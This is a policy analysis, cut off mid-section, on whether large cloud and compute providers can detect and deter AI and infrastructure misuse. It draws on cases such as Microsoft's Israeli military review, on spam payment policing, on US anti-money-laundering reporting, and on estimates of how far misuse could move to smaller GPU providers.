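On August 6, 2025, the Guardian reported that a unit of the Israeli military was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store phone calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. In May, Microsoft (2025) had published a review that found no breach of its terms. After the Guardian's report, it began a second review with the law firm Covington & Burling. On September 25, Microsoft's president told employees that the company had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services.

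Smith (2025), in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, wrote that Microsoft did not open the customer's files, because its privacy commitments forbid this, and searched its own financial records, internal documents and messages instead. This material supported parts of the Guardian's story, including details of the Israeli defense ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Smith thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

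Business records were therefore enough to support an accusation, but Microsoft did not recognize a problem from them until an outsider told it where to look. Identity checks would not have helped, because Microsoft knew who the customer was. It needed to know what the recordings were and how the military had obtained them.

The unit may have moved the data before Microsoft acted. The Guardian's sources said the unit moved it in early August and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud, according to the technology news site GeekWire. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's request for comment.

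Microsoft finished the inquiry in June 2026 and said that its factual findings had not changed. It promised tighter human rights controls for work with national security agencies, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* (2026). Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation Follow Up* confirmed that neither the company nor its lawyers had accessed the military's content. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* noted that the inquiry therefore never examined what the data contained.

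The five cases compare as follows:

| Case | Who noticed | Signal | How fast the provider acted | What size contributed | What size did not contribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-2139 | Microsoft | Prohibited images made with customers' keys | Lawsuit after nearly five months | Investigators and lawyers | A view of the group's activity at other companies |
| Distillation of Claude | Anthropic, sometimes with other firms' help | Repetitive prompts from coordinated accounts | Not published | A view across thousands of accounts | A way to keep banned users out |
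| Funnull | Silent Push; Amazon says it already knew | Addresses that led to the same domain names | Days or weeks for most addresses | Staff and systems to remove many addresses | The clue that connected the accounts |
| NoName057(16) | Victims and network security firms | Attack traffic | Too late even within an hour | Little | Prevention |
| Israeli military unit | The Guardian | Information from its sources | Fifty days after the report | Resources for a formal inquiry | Knowledge of the stored data |

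### What a count of caught cases measures

All five cases involve well-known companies. Perhaps large providers catch more abuse because they look harder, or perhaps they host more because it hides in their volume. The number of cases a provider catches can't settle this, since it depends on both:

cases caught = cases of abuse × share caught

Consider three imaginary providers:

| Provider | Cases of abuse | Share caught | Caught | Missed |
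|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 80% | 800 | 200 |
| B | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 900 |
| C | 8,000 | 10% | 800 | 7,200 |

A and B have the same amount of abuse, but A would report eight times as much. A and C would report the same number of cases, although C misses 36 times as many as A does. A regulator that treated a high number of reported cases as a sign of negligence would discourage monitoring, as the Prodigy ruling risked doing.

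The number of reports a company makes of child sexual abuse material depends partly on how thoroughly it searches. US law requires online services to report such material when they know about it, but does not require them to search for it. A company that scans every image will therefore report much more than one that scans none, even if their customers behave the same way. The figures can also change from year to year because a company has improved its software or encrypted its customers' files.

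Measuring abuse separately from a provider's effort to find it requires data that doesn't come from the provider. Silent Push's count of the addresses Funnull rented comes fairly close, because public records show those addresses whether or not the cloud company has noticed them. Silent Push found about six times as many at Amazon as at Microsoft, although Amazon's share of cloud spending was only about one and a half times as large. The difference might mean that Amazon was much more careless.

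But this count also rises when a provider works harder. Suppose Funnull wants to keep N addresses working for T days, and each one lasts L days before the provider removes it. The number it uses in total is:

N × T / L

To keep 100 addresses working for 360 days, Funnull would need 1,200 if each lasted 30 days, but only 200 if each lasted 180. Amazon's higher count could therefore mean that it removed addresses six times as fast as Microsoft. Silent Push later found one set of Amazon addresses that typically lasted about a month and Microsoft addresses that stayed in use for months, but it also found an Amazon address that lasted seven months. These are selected examples, not averages, and Funnull may have used more Amazon addresses because it preferred Amazon.

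The number of addresses in use on one day is a better guide, though faster removal still lowers it. Silent Push's snapshot from December 2024 contained 438 addresses, of which Amazon and Microsoft would have supplied about 175, or nearly 40%. Hosts in Asia supplied much of the rest. The two companies' share was somewhat below their share of cloud spending, which was about half in 2025, so they did not supply more of this network than their size would suggest. But this is only one network, and cloud spending is a loose measure of how many websites a company hosts.

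### Where volume hides abuse

There is better evidence that a large cloud hides abuse from everyone except the cloud company. Hummel told Krebs on Security that attackers used to send most of their disruptive traffic through botnets (large groups of hacked devices), but now send the vast majority through major cloud providers. One cloud address can serve thousands of websites, so a business that blocks it may lose access to many legitimate ones. Recorded Future (2026), another security company, expects criminals to keep using services such as Cloudflare to blend in with ordinary traffic.

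Amazon disputed part of this in its reply to Silent Push, saying that blocking a public cloud address was no harder than blocking any other. That is true of the technical step, but it doesn't resolve the concern about legitimate websites at the same address.

If most of a small host's customers are criminals, other companies can block all traffic from it and lose very little. They can't do the same to Amazon without losing access to many legitimate services. As hosting moves to a few large clouds, outsiders are therefore less able to protect themselves and rely more on the provider, which can still connect an IP address used for abuse to a customer account if it investigates.

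This matters for misuse that sends traffic to victims, such as phishing or an AI system that probes other companies' networks for weaknesses. It makes little difference when someone uses rented chips to work on a pathogen, because that work need not send anything to a victim's network, and outsiders would have no traffic to block however many providers there were.

On the available evidence, both explanations are partly right. Microsoft and Anthropic caught abuse of hosted models because they had built systems to look for it, and large firms can afford better systems. With rented servers, volume protected abusers from outsiders, and the cloud companies did not fully make up for this. But how much effort a large company makes may matter as much as its size. In 2025 and 2026, Silent Push found Cloudflare addresses that had served one of the network's domains for over 14 months, while most of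 the earlier Amazon addresses had lasted only weeks.

### Cases that stay out of view

The public learns about abuse only if someone notices it and decides to publish. Suppose providers notice 300 out of 1,000 cases and publish three, and outsiders expose two more. The public would know of five cases, which would be a poor guide to the other 995.

Companies also have reasons to publish some cases and not others. Microsoft named members of Storm-2139 to deter other criminals, and Anthropic wanted governments and other companies to act on distillation. In both cases, the company's own monitoring had worked. The Funnull and Israeli military cases were more embarrassing for the providers, and it was a security company that revealed the first and a newspaper the second. In May 2026, rights groups including EFF, which campaigns for digital privacy and free expression, wrote to Microsoft demanding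 that it release the findings of its Israel inquiry. Microsoft published a summary the following month.

Outsiders choose their cases too. Silent Push sells tools for tracking networks like Funnull, so it has a commercial reason to present them as a serious threat that cloud companies are failing to stop. The public records it uses also cover only abuse that involves website names, so they would reveal nothing about a customer who rented chips and kept the results private.

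None of the five cases involves someone who trained a dangerous model on rented chips or ran an open-weight model on them. Such misuse may be rare, but an IaaS provider could also easily have missed it, especially if no victim complained. Small providers are absent too, apart from CTG Server, which Silent Push found from outside. A neocloud without an abuse team would have few cases to publish, even if many of its customers were misusing its chips.

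## What do payment networks show?

Banks and card networks have policed their customers much longer than cloud companies have. US law has required banks to report large cash transactions since the early 1970s, and Egan and Heim modeled their scheme for compute providers partly on the rules that followed. Researchers and government auditors have measured how well this policing works, which hardly anyone has done for compute.

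### Who answers for a card payment

At least five parties take part when someone pays an online shop by card. The cardholder gives the card number to the merchant, which passes it to its own bank, the acquiring bank. That bank asks the cardholder's bank, the issuing bank, to approve the payment. The request travels over a card network such as Visa or Mastercard, which connects thousands of banks.

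*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) explains that, of these parties, the acquiring bank carries most of the risk. If customers dispute their payments and the merchant has disappeared, the bank has to cover the loss, so it assesses merchants before giving them accounts. A low-risk shop might pay less than 2% of its sales in fees. An online pharmacy might pay 10% or more, and the bank might also hold back another 10% of the pharmacy's revenue for three to six months as security.

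The card network sets rules for the banks. It can fine an acquiring bank that serves a prohibited merchant and, as a last resort, stop the bank from offering merchant accounts. The issuing bank can refuse individual payments. Before it decides, it can see the amount, the acquiring bank, the country and a four-digit code for the merchant's type of business.

### Three banks and 95% of the spam

The best evidence for policing through a few intermediaries comes from a study of spam. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) investigated which services behind spam-advertised shops would be hardest to replace. Most of these shops belonged to affiliate programs, which handled payment and delivery and paid spammers a commission on each sale.

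The researchers collected nearly a billion links from spam sent between August and October 2010. They visited the websites, picked out those that sold medicines, replica luxury goods or counterfeit software, and matched them to affiliate programs. They tried to place 120 orders. Banks authorized 76, and the researchers used the card issuer's records to identify the acquiring bank that had handled each one.

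Only 13 banks appeared in the records, and three of them served over 95% of the goods that the spam advertised. The researchers weighted this figure by the volume of spam, so it isn't the three banks' share of sales. They also assumed that all the shops in a program used the same bank, which repeated orders nearly always confirmed.

Other services were concentrated too. One Russian company had registered almost 40% of the domain names, and 100 internet addresses hosted the sites behind over 80% of the spam. But a seller could buy a new domain name for under a dollar and rent a new server for about $30 a month, while a new merchant account took at least five days, and often weeks. The researchers placed more orders over the next four months and found that many programs had changed banks, but only one new bank appeared.

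The banks were a bottleneck because sellers could not easily replace them. Hosting was not a bottleneck, although a few addresses carried most of the traffic. The small number of banks serving these merchants had little to do with concentration in banking as a whole. Thousands of banks could have served them but few were willing to, so mergers among the unwilling banks would have made no difference.

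### Closing the accounts

The card networks already had rules against such merchants, but Levchenko and colleagues saw little sign that they had much effect. Around 2010, brand owners, payment companies and the White House agreed on a faster procedure. A brand owner buys a counterfeit product and sends the evidence to the card network, which identifies the acquiring bank and tells it to act or face a fine. In June 2011, Visa raised its fines and required banks that took on new high-risk online merchants to have $100 million in equity capital.

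McCoy and colleagues followed 40 affiliate programs over two years, 25 selling medicines and 15 selling software. They attempted 676 orders and completed 429, through 30 banks. They also obtained details of about 170 complaints. In all but a few cases, the merchant account disappeared within 30 days of the complaint.

The table shows what happened to the researchers' next order from a program after one of its accounts went out of use.

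| Next order | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint against a pharmacy (32) | Complaint against a software seller (16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 9% | 13% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 78% | 50% |
| No further order succeeded | 18% | 13% | 38% |

Complaints clearly pushed sellers to other banks, but they didn't stop the pharmacies from taking payments any more often than other account closures did. A forced move was still expensive because the old bank could keep the money it had held back, often more than $1 million.

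Six of the 16 software accounts is a small number, but messages from the sellers support the finding. In November 2011, one program told its advertisers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A forum member soon reported that all the programs selling software had closed. McCoy and colleagues think the campaign succeeded because one software company pursued every program and complained again each time a program found a new bank. Even banks that specialized in risky merchants then had no reason to accept these programs. One pharmacy advertiser wrote that Visa was "burning us with napalm", but the complaints against pharmacies were less thorough, and the pharmacies were more profitable.

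*Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals* (Park, 2016) tested the same approach on services that knock websites offline for a fee. The approach again limited what the criminals could do and made accepting payments riskier for them.

### How the sellers adapted

The complaints depended on test purchases, so sellers tried to identify the test buyers. Fourteen pharmacy programs telephoned customers to confirm their orders, and some asked for a scan of a driver's license or a prescription. These checks also put off real customers. An advertiser for a program that demanded photo identification wrote that only about 10% of orders now went through.

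Two programs that sold counterfeit software stopped selling the products of the company that had complained but kept selling other companies' software. Their banks kept the accounts open because only a brand's owner could complain about counterfeits. Some pharmacies replaced brand-name drugs with generic versions, also to avoid complaints from brand owners.

Others hid what they were selling. In 2010, nearly 90% of the pharmacy payments carried the correct business code. After Visa classified those codes as high-risk, sellers or their payment companies began using codes for groceries or cosmetics, and by mid-2012 almost 70% of recent payments had the wrong code. One software seller took payments through the account of a car rental agency in Spain. A label that identifies bad customers thus becomes less reliable once someone acts on it, and the same would probably happen if compute providers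 relied on what customers declare about their work.

Programs that lost card payments tried checks, Western Union, PayPal and Bitcoin, with little success, because most customers wanted to pay by card. Criminals now have more options. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) cites a US Treasury analysis that identified about $12.7 billion in suspicious activity linked to cryptocurrency investment scams between September 2023 and December 2025. A study of sellers who depended on Visa in 2011 may therefore overstate what the card networks could achieve today.

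### Fifteen years of missing reports

The history of cash reporting by banks is less encouraging. Rules under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 require banks to file a currency transaction report when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act Reporting Requirements Have Not Yet Met Expectations* (1981), a review by Congress's auditors, found that investigators did not use the reports widely and that nobody knew how useful they could be.

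Many banks were not filing currency reports properly either. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Capitol Hill Probers Still Zero in on Bank of Boston*, the bank pleaded guilty in February 1985 because it had not reported cash dealings worth $1.2 billion with nine banks abroad. It paid a $500,000 fine, a record at the time. The government had received 68,218 currency reports in January 1985. A year later it was receiving more than 270,000 a month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Banks quadrupled their reports of cash transfers* (1986).

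Customers can hardly have quadrupled their use of cash in a year, so most of the increase must have come from banks that had ignored the rule. The fine was only about 42 cents for every $1,000 the bank had failed to report, so the criminal conviction and the publicity probably frightened other banks more.

Large banks had followed reporting rules no better than small ones. The Christian Science Monitor's *US turns closer scrutiny on banks in money laundering* describes a $2.25 million penalty against Crocker National Bank, the country's eleventh largest, for $3.98 billion in unreported transactions. The Los Angeles Times' *B of A Fined $4.75 Million for Not Reporting Cash Dealings* reports a later, larger penalty against Bank of America. The government had few big banks to supervise, but this did not help until it began to punish them.

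### Structuring around $10,000

Customers can get around a fixed threshold by splitting a large transaction into smaller ones, which bankers call structuring. Someone with $27,000 in cash, for example, can make three deposits of $9,000. Quimbee's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A* summarizes a case in which a customer withdrew more than $10,000 on 31 occasions by cashing two to four smaller checks at the same time. The bank filed no reports, and a jury convicted it of 31 violations. An appeals court upheld the verdict and treated the bank as knowing everything its employees collectively knew. Under a similar principle for compute, a provider could not excuse itself on the grounds that each sales office had seen only part of a customer's order.

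Congress made structuring itself a crime in 1986. Since 1996, banks have also had to file suspicious activity reports, which have no single trigger. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, explains that the rules deliberately leave "suspicious" vague so that criminals can't simply stay below a known limit. A series of deposits just under $10,000 is itself suspicious. According to the Cato Institute's *Modernizing the BSA for Financial Crime in the 21st Century* (2026), testimony from a think tank critical of the system, the two most common reasons for these reports are transactions below the threshold and doubt about the source of the customer's money. Terrorism accounts for 0.013% of reports.

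Inflation has also made the fixed $10,000 threshold stricter by bringing more ordinary transactions above it. GAO calculated that $10,000 in 1972 was worth about $72,880 in 2023, and that adjusting the threshold for inflation would have cut the number of currency reports by at least 90% a year since 2014. A fixed limit on computing power has the opposite problem, because more efficient training moves dangerous work below it.

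### What investigators do with the reports

Financial firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports and 21.5 million currency reports in the year to September 2025, according to *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) from FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects the reports. Investigators accessed about 5.4% of the currency reports filed from 2014 to 2023, according to regreport.info's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024).

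An unread report can still become useful if its subject is later investigated. In 2025, the main suspect appeared in at least one report in 88.6% of the cases opened by the tax authority's criminal investigators, but only 11.7% of their investigations began with a report. The FBI could link reports to 38.8% of its active investigations into complex financial crime and 15.1% of those into international terrorism, though a link doesn't prove that a report helped. Investigators seem to use the reports more often as records to search than as reasons to open a case, which supports Heim and colleagues' view that record keeping is a realistic role for compute providers.

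FinCEN can also send a suspect's name to thousands of institutions and ask whether they have a matching account or transaction. In 2025, it made 1,065 such requests about 6,883 people and companies. The system reached 13,887 institutions and produced 64,259 matches, or about nine per name. Separately, more than 7,200 institutions have registered to share information with one another about suspected money laundering and terrorism. Only about 1.4% of suspicious activity reports mention this sharing, so banks use it much less than the law allows.

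The US government can search nearly all of the country's thousands of banks at once because the banks have a legal duty to answer and follow a common procedure. The same should be possible for a few dozen neoclouds without merging them. However, a name search finds only customers who used their real names or whose false names investigators already know.

Checking who owns corporate customers has recently become harder for banks. In August 2026, FinCEN made US companies' exemption from the ownership register permanent, which removed a database that banks had hoped to use (Sanneh, 2026, *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks*). Banks must still check ownership themselves, and FinCEN is preparing a new rule on how they must identify customers and owners (Sanneh, 2026, *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements*).

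### Cost and criminal money

US financial firms spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022, or roughly $9,500 for each suspicious activity report filed that year. The second figure overstates the cost of a report, because the money also paid for identity checks, sanctions screening and much else. But it gives some idea of how expensive the system is compared with what investigators receive from it.

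Estimates suggest that financial monitoring has little effect on criminals. In 2011, the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seized or froze less than 1% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system, and probably about 0.2%. Nobody knows the total accurately, so these percentages could be wrong, but the 0.2% estimate would have to be fifty times too low for the true share to reach 10%.

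Seizures understate the benefit of payment controls. Takáts cites estimates that launderers charge their clients 5% to 15% of the money they handle. Nobody would pay that much if laundering were as easy as an ordinary bank transfer, so the controls probably make crime less profitable. The share of money frozen is also far above average when victims report thefts quickly. In 2025, partners of a FinCEN program for recovering stolen funds froze half of the $362.6 million reported to it.

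### Why fear of fines produces too many reports

Takáts built a model to show how a government that raises the fine for missing a crime, hoping to get better reports, can get worse ones. In the model, a bank monitors a transaction and gets a warning or no warning, neither of which is fully reliable. It then decides whether to report the transaction. The government can fine the bank for failing to report a transaction that turns out to be money laundering, but never for reporting a lawful one.

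Let c be the cost of filing a report, p the probability that the transaction is money laundering, I the probability that the government would discover this without a report, and F the fine. The bank saves money by reporting whenever the expected fine is larger than the cost of the report:

p × I × F > c

Suppose 1,000 out of 100,000 transactions are money laundering and the monitoring is right 90% of the time. It gives a warning for 900 of the criminal transactions and 9,900 of the lawful ones. The probability of laundering is then 900/10,800, or 8.3%, after a warning, and 100/89,200, or 0.11%, without one. If a report costs $50 and the government would discover 10% of unreported laundering, the bank's choice depends on the fine:

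| Fine for a missed case | What the bank reports | Number of reports | Share that are money laundering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $6,000 | Nothing | 0 | – |
| $6,000 to about $446,000 | Transactions with a warning | 10,800 | 8.3% |
| Above about $446,000 | Everything | 100,000 | 1% |

The lower limit would be somewhat higher if it also had to cover the cost of monitoring. Investigators with time for 1,000 randomly chosen reports would find about 83 cases of laundering at the moderate fine and 10 at the high one. At the high fine, the reports are no more informative than a list of all the bank's customers. The people banks had wrongly reported included Bob Dole, a former leader of the US Senate.

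In the model, a report can't convey how suspicious the bank is. Real reports include a written explanation, so they would rarely become completely useless, but people have to read millions of them.

Takáts found that US fines and reports rose steeply from the late 1990s, while prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. This fits the model, but prosecutors may have brought fewer cases for other reasons. However, a more careful study, *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019), compared Italian banks before and after inspections, using other banks as a control, and found that inspections led to more reports, including more high-quality ones. Supervision therefore doesn't have to produce useless reports, although an inspection that examines how a bank makes decisions may affect it differently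 from a large fine for each missed case.

Takáts proposed lower fines and a small fee for each report, so that banks would also pay for false alarms. US regulators have moved partly in this direction. Morrison Foerster describes their proposals from April and July 2026 to concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures and focus less on minor technical ones. Over-reporting could be a worse problem for compute providers than for banks, because dangerous uses of AI are probably much rarer than money laundering. A provider that faced heavy fines for every missed case might report every customer with an unusual workload.

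### TD Bank

A bank can also break the rules by hardly monitoring at all, even when it is large enough to afford a good system. In October 2024, TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to failing to maintain a proper anti-money-laundering program. The IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024) says that the bank left 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024.

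Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through the bank. One network gave employees over $57,000 in gift cards and deposited large amounts of cash. Five employees helped another network by issuing dozens of cash cards, which the launderers used in Colombia. More than $5 billion also passed through accounts after the bank decided to close them.

Regulators and TD Bank's own auditors had repeatedly warned about its monitoring. Executives nevertheless insisted that the budget not grow from year to year, and the bank added no new monitoring scenarios from 2014 to late 2022. TD Bank had the advantage of size that supporters of concentration hope for, since it could spread the cost of a better system over millions of customers, but management preferred to save the money.

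The Justice Department's penalty against TD Bank was almost $1.9 billion, and ICIJ's *TD Bank hit with $3B penalty in U.S. money laundering settlement* puts the total with other agencies' penalties at about $3 billion. A penalty that large should get other banks' attention, but it came after almost a decade of failures. Those failures gave criminals access to a tenth-ranked bank's entire network of branches and cash machines, much more than they would gain from similar failures at a small bank.

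### Cutting off lawful customers

Payment companies can close the accounts of people who have broken no law, as well as those of criminals. In December 2010, after WikiLeaks began publishing secret US diplomatic cables, Visa, Mastercard, PayPal, Bank of America and Western Union stopped handling donations to it. No court had ordered them to. WikiLeaks said it lost 95% of its revenue. In 2013, Iceland's Supreme Court ordered Visa's local partner to process the payments again.

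Amazon had removed WikiLeaks from its servers a few days before the blockade, after a senator's staff asked about it. Amazon said it did so because WikiLeaks had violated its terms. WikiLeaks found other hosts within days, but it could not replace the card networks. Levchenko and colleagues measured the same difference between hosting and payments among spammers.

A 2025 dispute over video games shows how hard it can be to tell who made such a decision. Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, urged payment companies to stop serving stores that sold games depicting rape and incest. In July, the store Steam removed some adult games and banned content that might break its payment companies' rules. A smaller store, itch.io, hid all its adult games from search during a review, including many that the campaign had not named.

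Mastercard replied that it had not evaluated any game and that it allowed all lawful purchases. Valve, which owns Steam, said that Mastercard had communicated with Valve's payment processors and their banks, and that the processors had cited a Mastercard rule about transactions that could damage its brand. Both accounts could be accurate. A vague rule at the top of the chain can lead a company lower down to remove lawful products to be safe, and the customer then has nobody to appeal to.

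Banks also close individual accounts that would cost more to check than they bring in. Charities that work in war zones and small money transfer companies have complained about this for years. A bank risks a fine if it keeps an unusual customer but loses only a little business if it turns the customer away. A cloud company with a duty to prevent misuse would face a similar choice about whether to serve a small laboratory that studies dangerous viruses.

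Secrecy makes mistakes harder to correct. A bank must not reveal that it has filed a suspicious activity report, which can make it reluctant to explain why it closed an account. In September 2026, US regulators clarified that banks may tell a customer that a closure relates to suspected fraud, and may discuss the underlying transactions. This followed an August 2025 executive order in which President Trump told regulators to stop banks from refusing customers for political reasons or because of "reputation risk". These measures could help honest customers, but they may also make banks slower to drop clients they suspect of wrongdoing but can't prove anything against.

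### How far compute resembles payments

Payment companies can examine each card sale separately and see its amount, merchant and bank. An investigator can identify the merchant's bank by buying something for a few tens of dollars. Among compute services, hosted models come closest to this. A customer who rents chips doesn't send the provider a comparable series of labeled records, and outsiders can make a test purchase only if that customer sells a service. If a criminal group sells access to a model that writes malicious software, for example, investigators could buy access and try to trace the server, much as McCoy and colleagues traced banks.

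| | Counterfeit goods sold by card | Abuse of a hosted model | Large training run on rented chips | Open-weight model on rented chips | Model on own hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the intermediary sees | Every sale | Normally every prompt and response | Scale, and often that it is training | Scale, and perhaps that it is inference | No intermediary |
| How hard the service is to replace | Days or weeks, and lost deposits | Easy with stolen or false accounts, if the operator doesn't link them | Hard, because few companies have enough linked chips | Easy | Nothing to replace |
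| When the offender needs permission | At every sale | At every request | Until training ends | While renting, from any provider | Never, once they have the model and the hardware |

Large training runs depend on computing clusters that are hard to replace, much as spammers depended on banks. A developer that loses its cluster may also lose weeks of work. A customer who loses eight chips is more like a spammer who has lost a web server, because both can find a replacement more easily.

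The cloud also lacks an equivalent of Visa, which can impose the same rules on thousands of competing banks and fine them for violations. Governments could impose such rules on compute providers by law. A chip maker such as Nvidia could require customer checks in its sales contracts, but its influence would be strongest before delivery, whereas a card network can penalize a bank over any later payment. Banks hold back money from risky customers, and compute providers could similarly require a deposit. This would make repeated false accounts more expensive but also exclude some students and small companies.

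Closing merchant accounts hurts people who commit crimes for profit because they need to keep receiving payments, but someone who uses a model to plan an attack may not need any. Takáts notes that terrorists mostly move lawfully obtained money, and that the September 11 attackers transferred only about $500,000. Such payments look ordinary to anyone who doesn't know their purpose. Running a small open-weight model presents the same difficulty, and once someone has downloaded the model to their own computer, they can use it without any company's approval.

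## Where does misuse go when large providers tighten their checks?

Someone turned away by Amazon or Microsoft can rent from a smaller company, try a different model or buy a computer. This movement of misuse to providers or hardware with weaker checks is called displacement. How much displacement to expect depends on what the person needs and how much of that they can still get without a check.

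### Coverage and market share

Coverage is the share of the capacity usable for a given misuse that is subject to effective checks:

coverage = usable capacity under effective checks / all usable capacity

A company with a large market share can add little to coverage. Google and Microsoft both offered Chinese companies Nvidia chips in data centers outside China, as Osawa and Holmes reported in *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips*. US rules allowed this, so the two companies' size did not keep those customers out. Chips that Meta keeps for its own work count in neither the numerator nor the denominator of coverage, because outsiders can't rent them.

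Suppose a customer wants to carry out a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days (8.64 × 10⁶ seconds), on H100s with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second that run at 40% of the peak:

10²⁶ / (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000 chips

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers hold 71% of the world's AI compute. If that share amounts to about 14 million H100-equivalents, then about 5.7 million are outside their control. The run needs about 29,000, or 0.5% of those. Checks would have to cover more than 99.85% of the world's AI compute to leave too little for the run.

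This calculation makes the checks look weaker than they are, because many of the 5.7 million chips are not for rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, an essay that builds on Epoch AI's data, estimates that at most about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 were commercially available to rent. Nobody has published how those 9 million are split between the hyperscalers and other providers. The table shows three possible splits, assuming that the hyperscalers check every customer perfectly and other providers don't check at all.

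| For rent outside the five | For rent from the five | Coverage | Share of outside rentals the run needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7 million | 3.3 million | 37% | 0.5% |
| 4 million | 5 million | 56% | 0.7% |
| 2 million | 7 million | 78% | 1.5% |

The top row is an upper limit, because the 5.7 million include chips that xAI and many Chinese companies use themselves. Even in the bottom row, the unchecked capacity is almost 70 times what the run needs.

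### Large training runs

A more serious obstacle for this customer is that the 29,000 chips need to be linked and available at the same time. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, believed that the 26 providers in its first rating of GPU clouds made up 90% of the rental market by volume. Its second rating covered 84 providers, and SemiAnalysis says it works with more than 200 providers, marketplaces and government-backed projects. ViaBandwidth's *State of GPU Cloud 2026 Q3* lists 588 operators.

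If 26 companies rent out 90% of 9 million H100-equivalents, the other 562 share about 900,000, or an average of 1,600 each. This average is very rough because the figures come from different dates and the directory includes resellers. Still, few of the small operators could probably host the run alone. Rules that covered a few dozen companies might therefore cover nearly every company that could rent out 29,000 linked chips.

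Large clusters are also hard to hide. If each H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, the run needs around 40 megawatts. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images and public documents to study a Chinese site with up to 286 megawatts for AI computing, and estimates that it had about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A 40-megawatt cluster inside a larger campus would be less conspicuous, though, and satellite images can't identify the tenant.

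The customer could instead split the run among many sites. If this halved the efficiency, the run would need 58,000 chips. That is still only about 1% of the capacity outside the hyperscalers, but it would take all the chips of 36 average small operators. The customer would have to negotiate with each operator, and any one might ask what the chips were for.

There is also little evidence that training over ordinary internet connections works at this scale. The models that Kryś and colleagues described in 2025 had about 10 billion parameters. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text, so a model of that size trained on a trillion tokens needs 6 × 10²² FLOP. The run in the example is over 1,600 times as large. Splitting a training run is therefore a more realistic way to avoid a low threshold than to avoid one set at the frontier.

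### Hosted models

When the operator of a hosted model closes a user's account, the user will probably try another account first, as the distillers Anthropic banned did, and might then try a different model. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that American cloud infrastructure also helps Chinese models spread. A user banned by Anthropic may therefore be able to send the same request to a Chinese open-weight model hosted by another company, perhaps on a hyperscaler's chips. The new host can still read the prompts, so the user has not escaped monitoring altogether, but what happens next depends on whether that host filters its traffic.

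Tighter checks seem to have made distillation harder. The Chinese company Z.AI planned to release its model GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but had not by November 26, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One unnamed person attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. This evidence is thin, but the explanation is plausible. A distiller needs a huge number of responses from one of the best models, which only a few companies offer, whereas someone who wants help with a phishing email needs a single response from a model that is good enough.

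### Open-weight models on a few rented chips

A chip's memory limits the size of the model it can run. The space that the weights take up is:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

Z.AI built another recent model, GLM-5.4, on a model with 750 billion parameters. Weights are commonly compressed to four bits per parameter, and at that size the model takes up 375 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so five could hold the weights, and a standard server with eight would leave room for the working data.

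Eight chips are about 0.00014% of the 5.7 million outside the five hyperscalers. The price isn't much of an obstacle either. A price comparison by Saturn Cloud, a software vendor, lists an H100 at $1.74 to $1.87 an hour on the marketplace Vast.ai and about $6.15 at CoreWeave. Eight of them would cost roughly $350 a day on Vast.ai and $1,180 at CoreWeave. At $2 an hour per chip, the large training run would cost about $139 million.

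The two customers also rent in different ways. Saturn Cloud divides the market into tiers. Frontier laboratories negotiate multi-year contracts for purpose-built clusters, and some providers rent out standard clusters but approve each customer first. Many neoclouds let customers sign up and start immediately. Marketplaces combine chips from various suppliers and have the lowest prices, but the quality is uneven. A customer who wants eight chips can use the cheapest tiers without dealing with a salesperson.

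Nobody appears to have published a survey of identity checks at neoclouds and marketplaces, and individual examples vary. Edgevana, a GPU seller, requires customers to complete a questionnaire, *Export-compliance KYC*, before they can buy. It takes about 15 minutes and asks for the company's registered address, every owner of at least 25%, the data center and the intended use. Edgevana says it reviews the answers, but most of them come from the customer. At the other extreme, Zuhair's *Chinese Engineers Reportedly Accessing NVIDIA’s High-End AI Chips* describes engineers who got around export controls through decentralized rental services, where no single company owns the machines.

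Even the number of providers to survey is uncertain. ViaBandwidth classifies 375 of its 588 operators as running their own hardware, 76 as resellers and 32 as marketplaces, and could not classify the other 105. It verified that the companies existed and had a network presence, but did not inspect their chips. Researchers could learn more through test purchases like those that exposed the spammers' banks, by trying to rent one GPU from each provider and recording what they had to prove before it started running.

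### Better models on smaller machines

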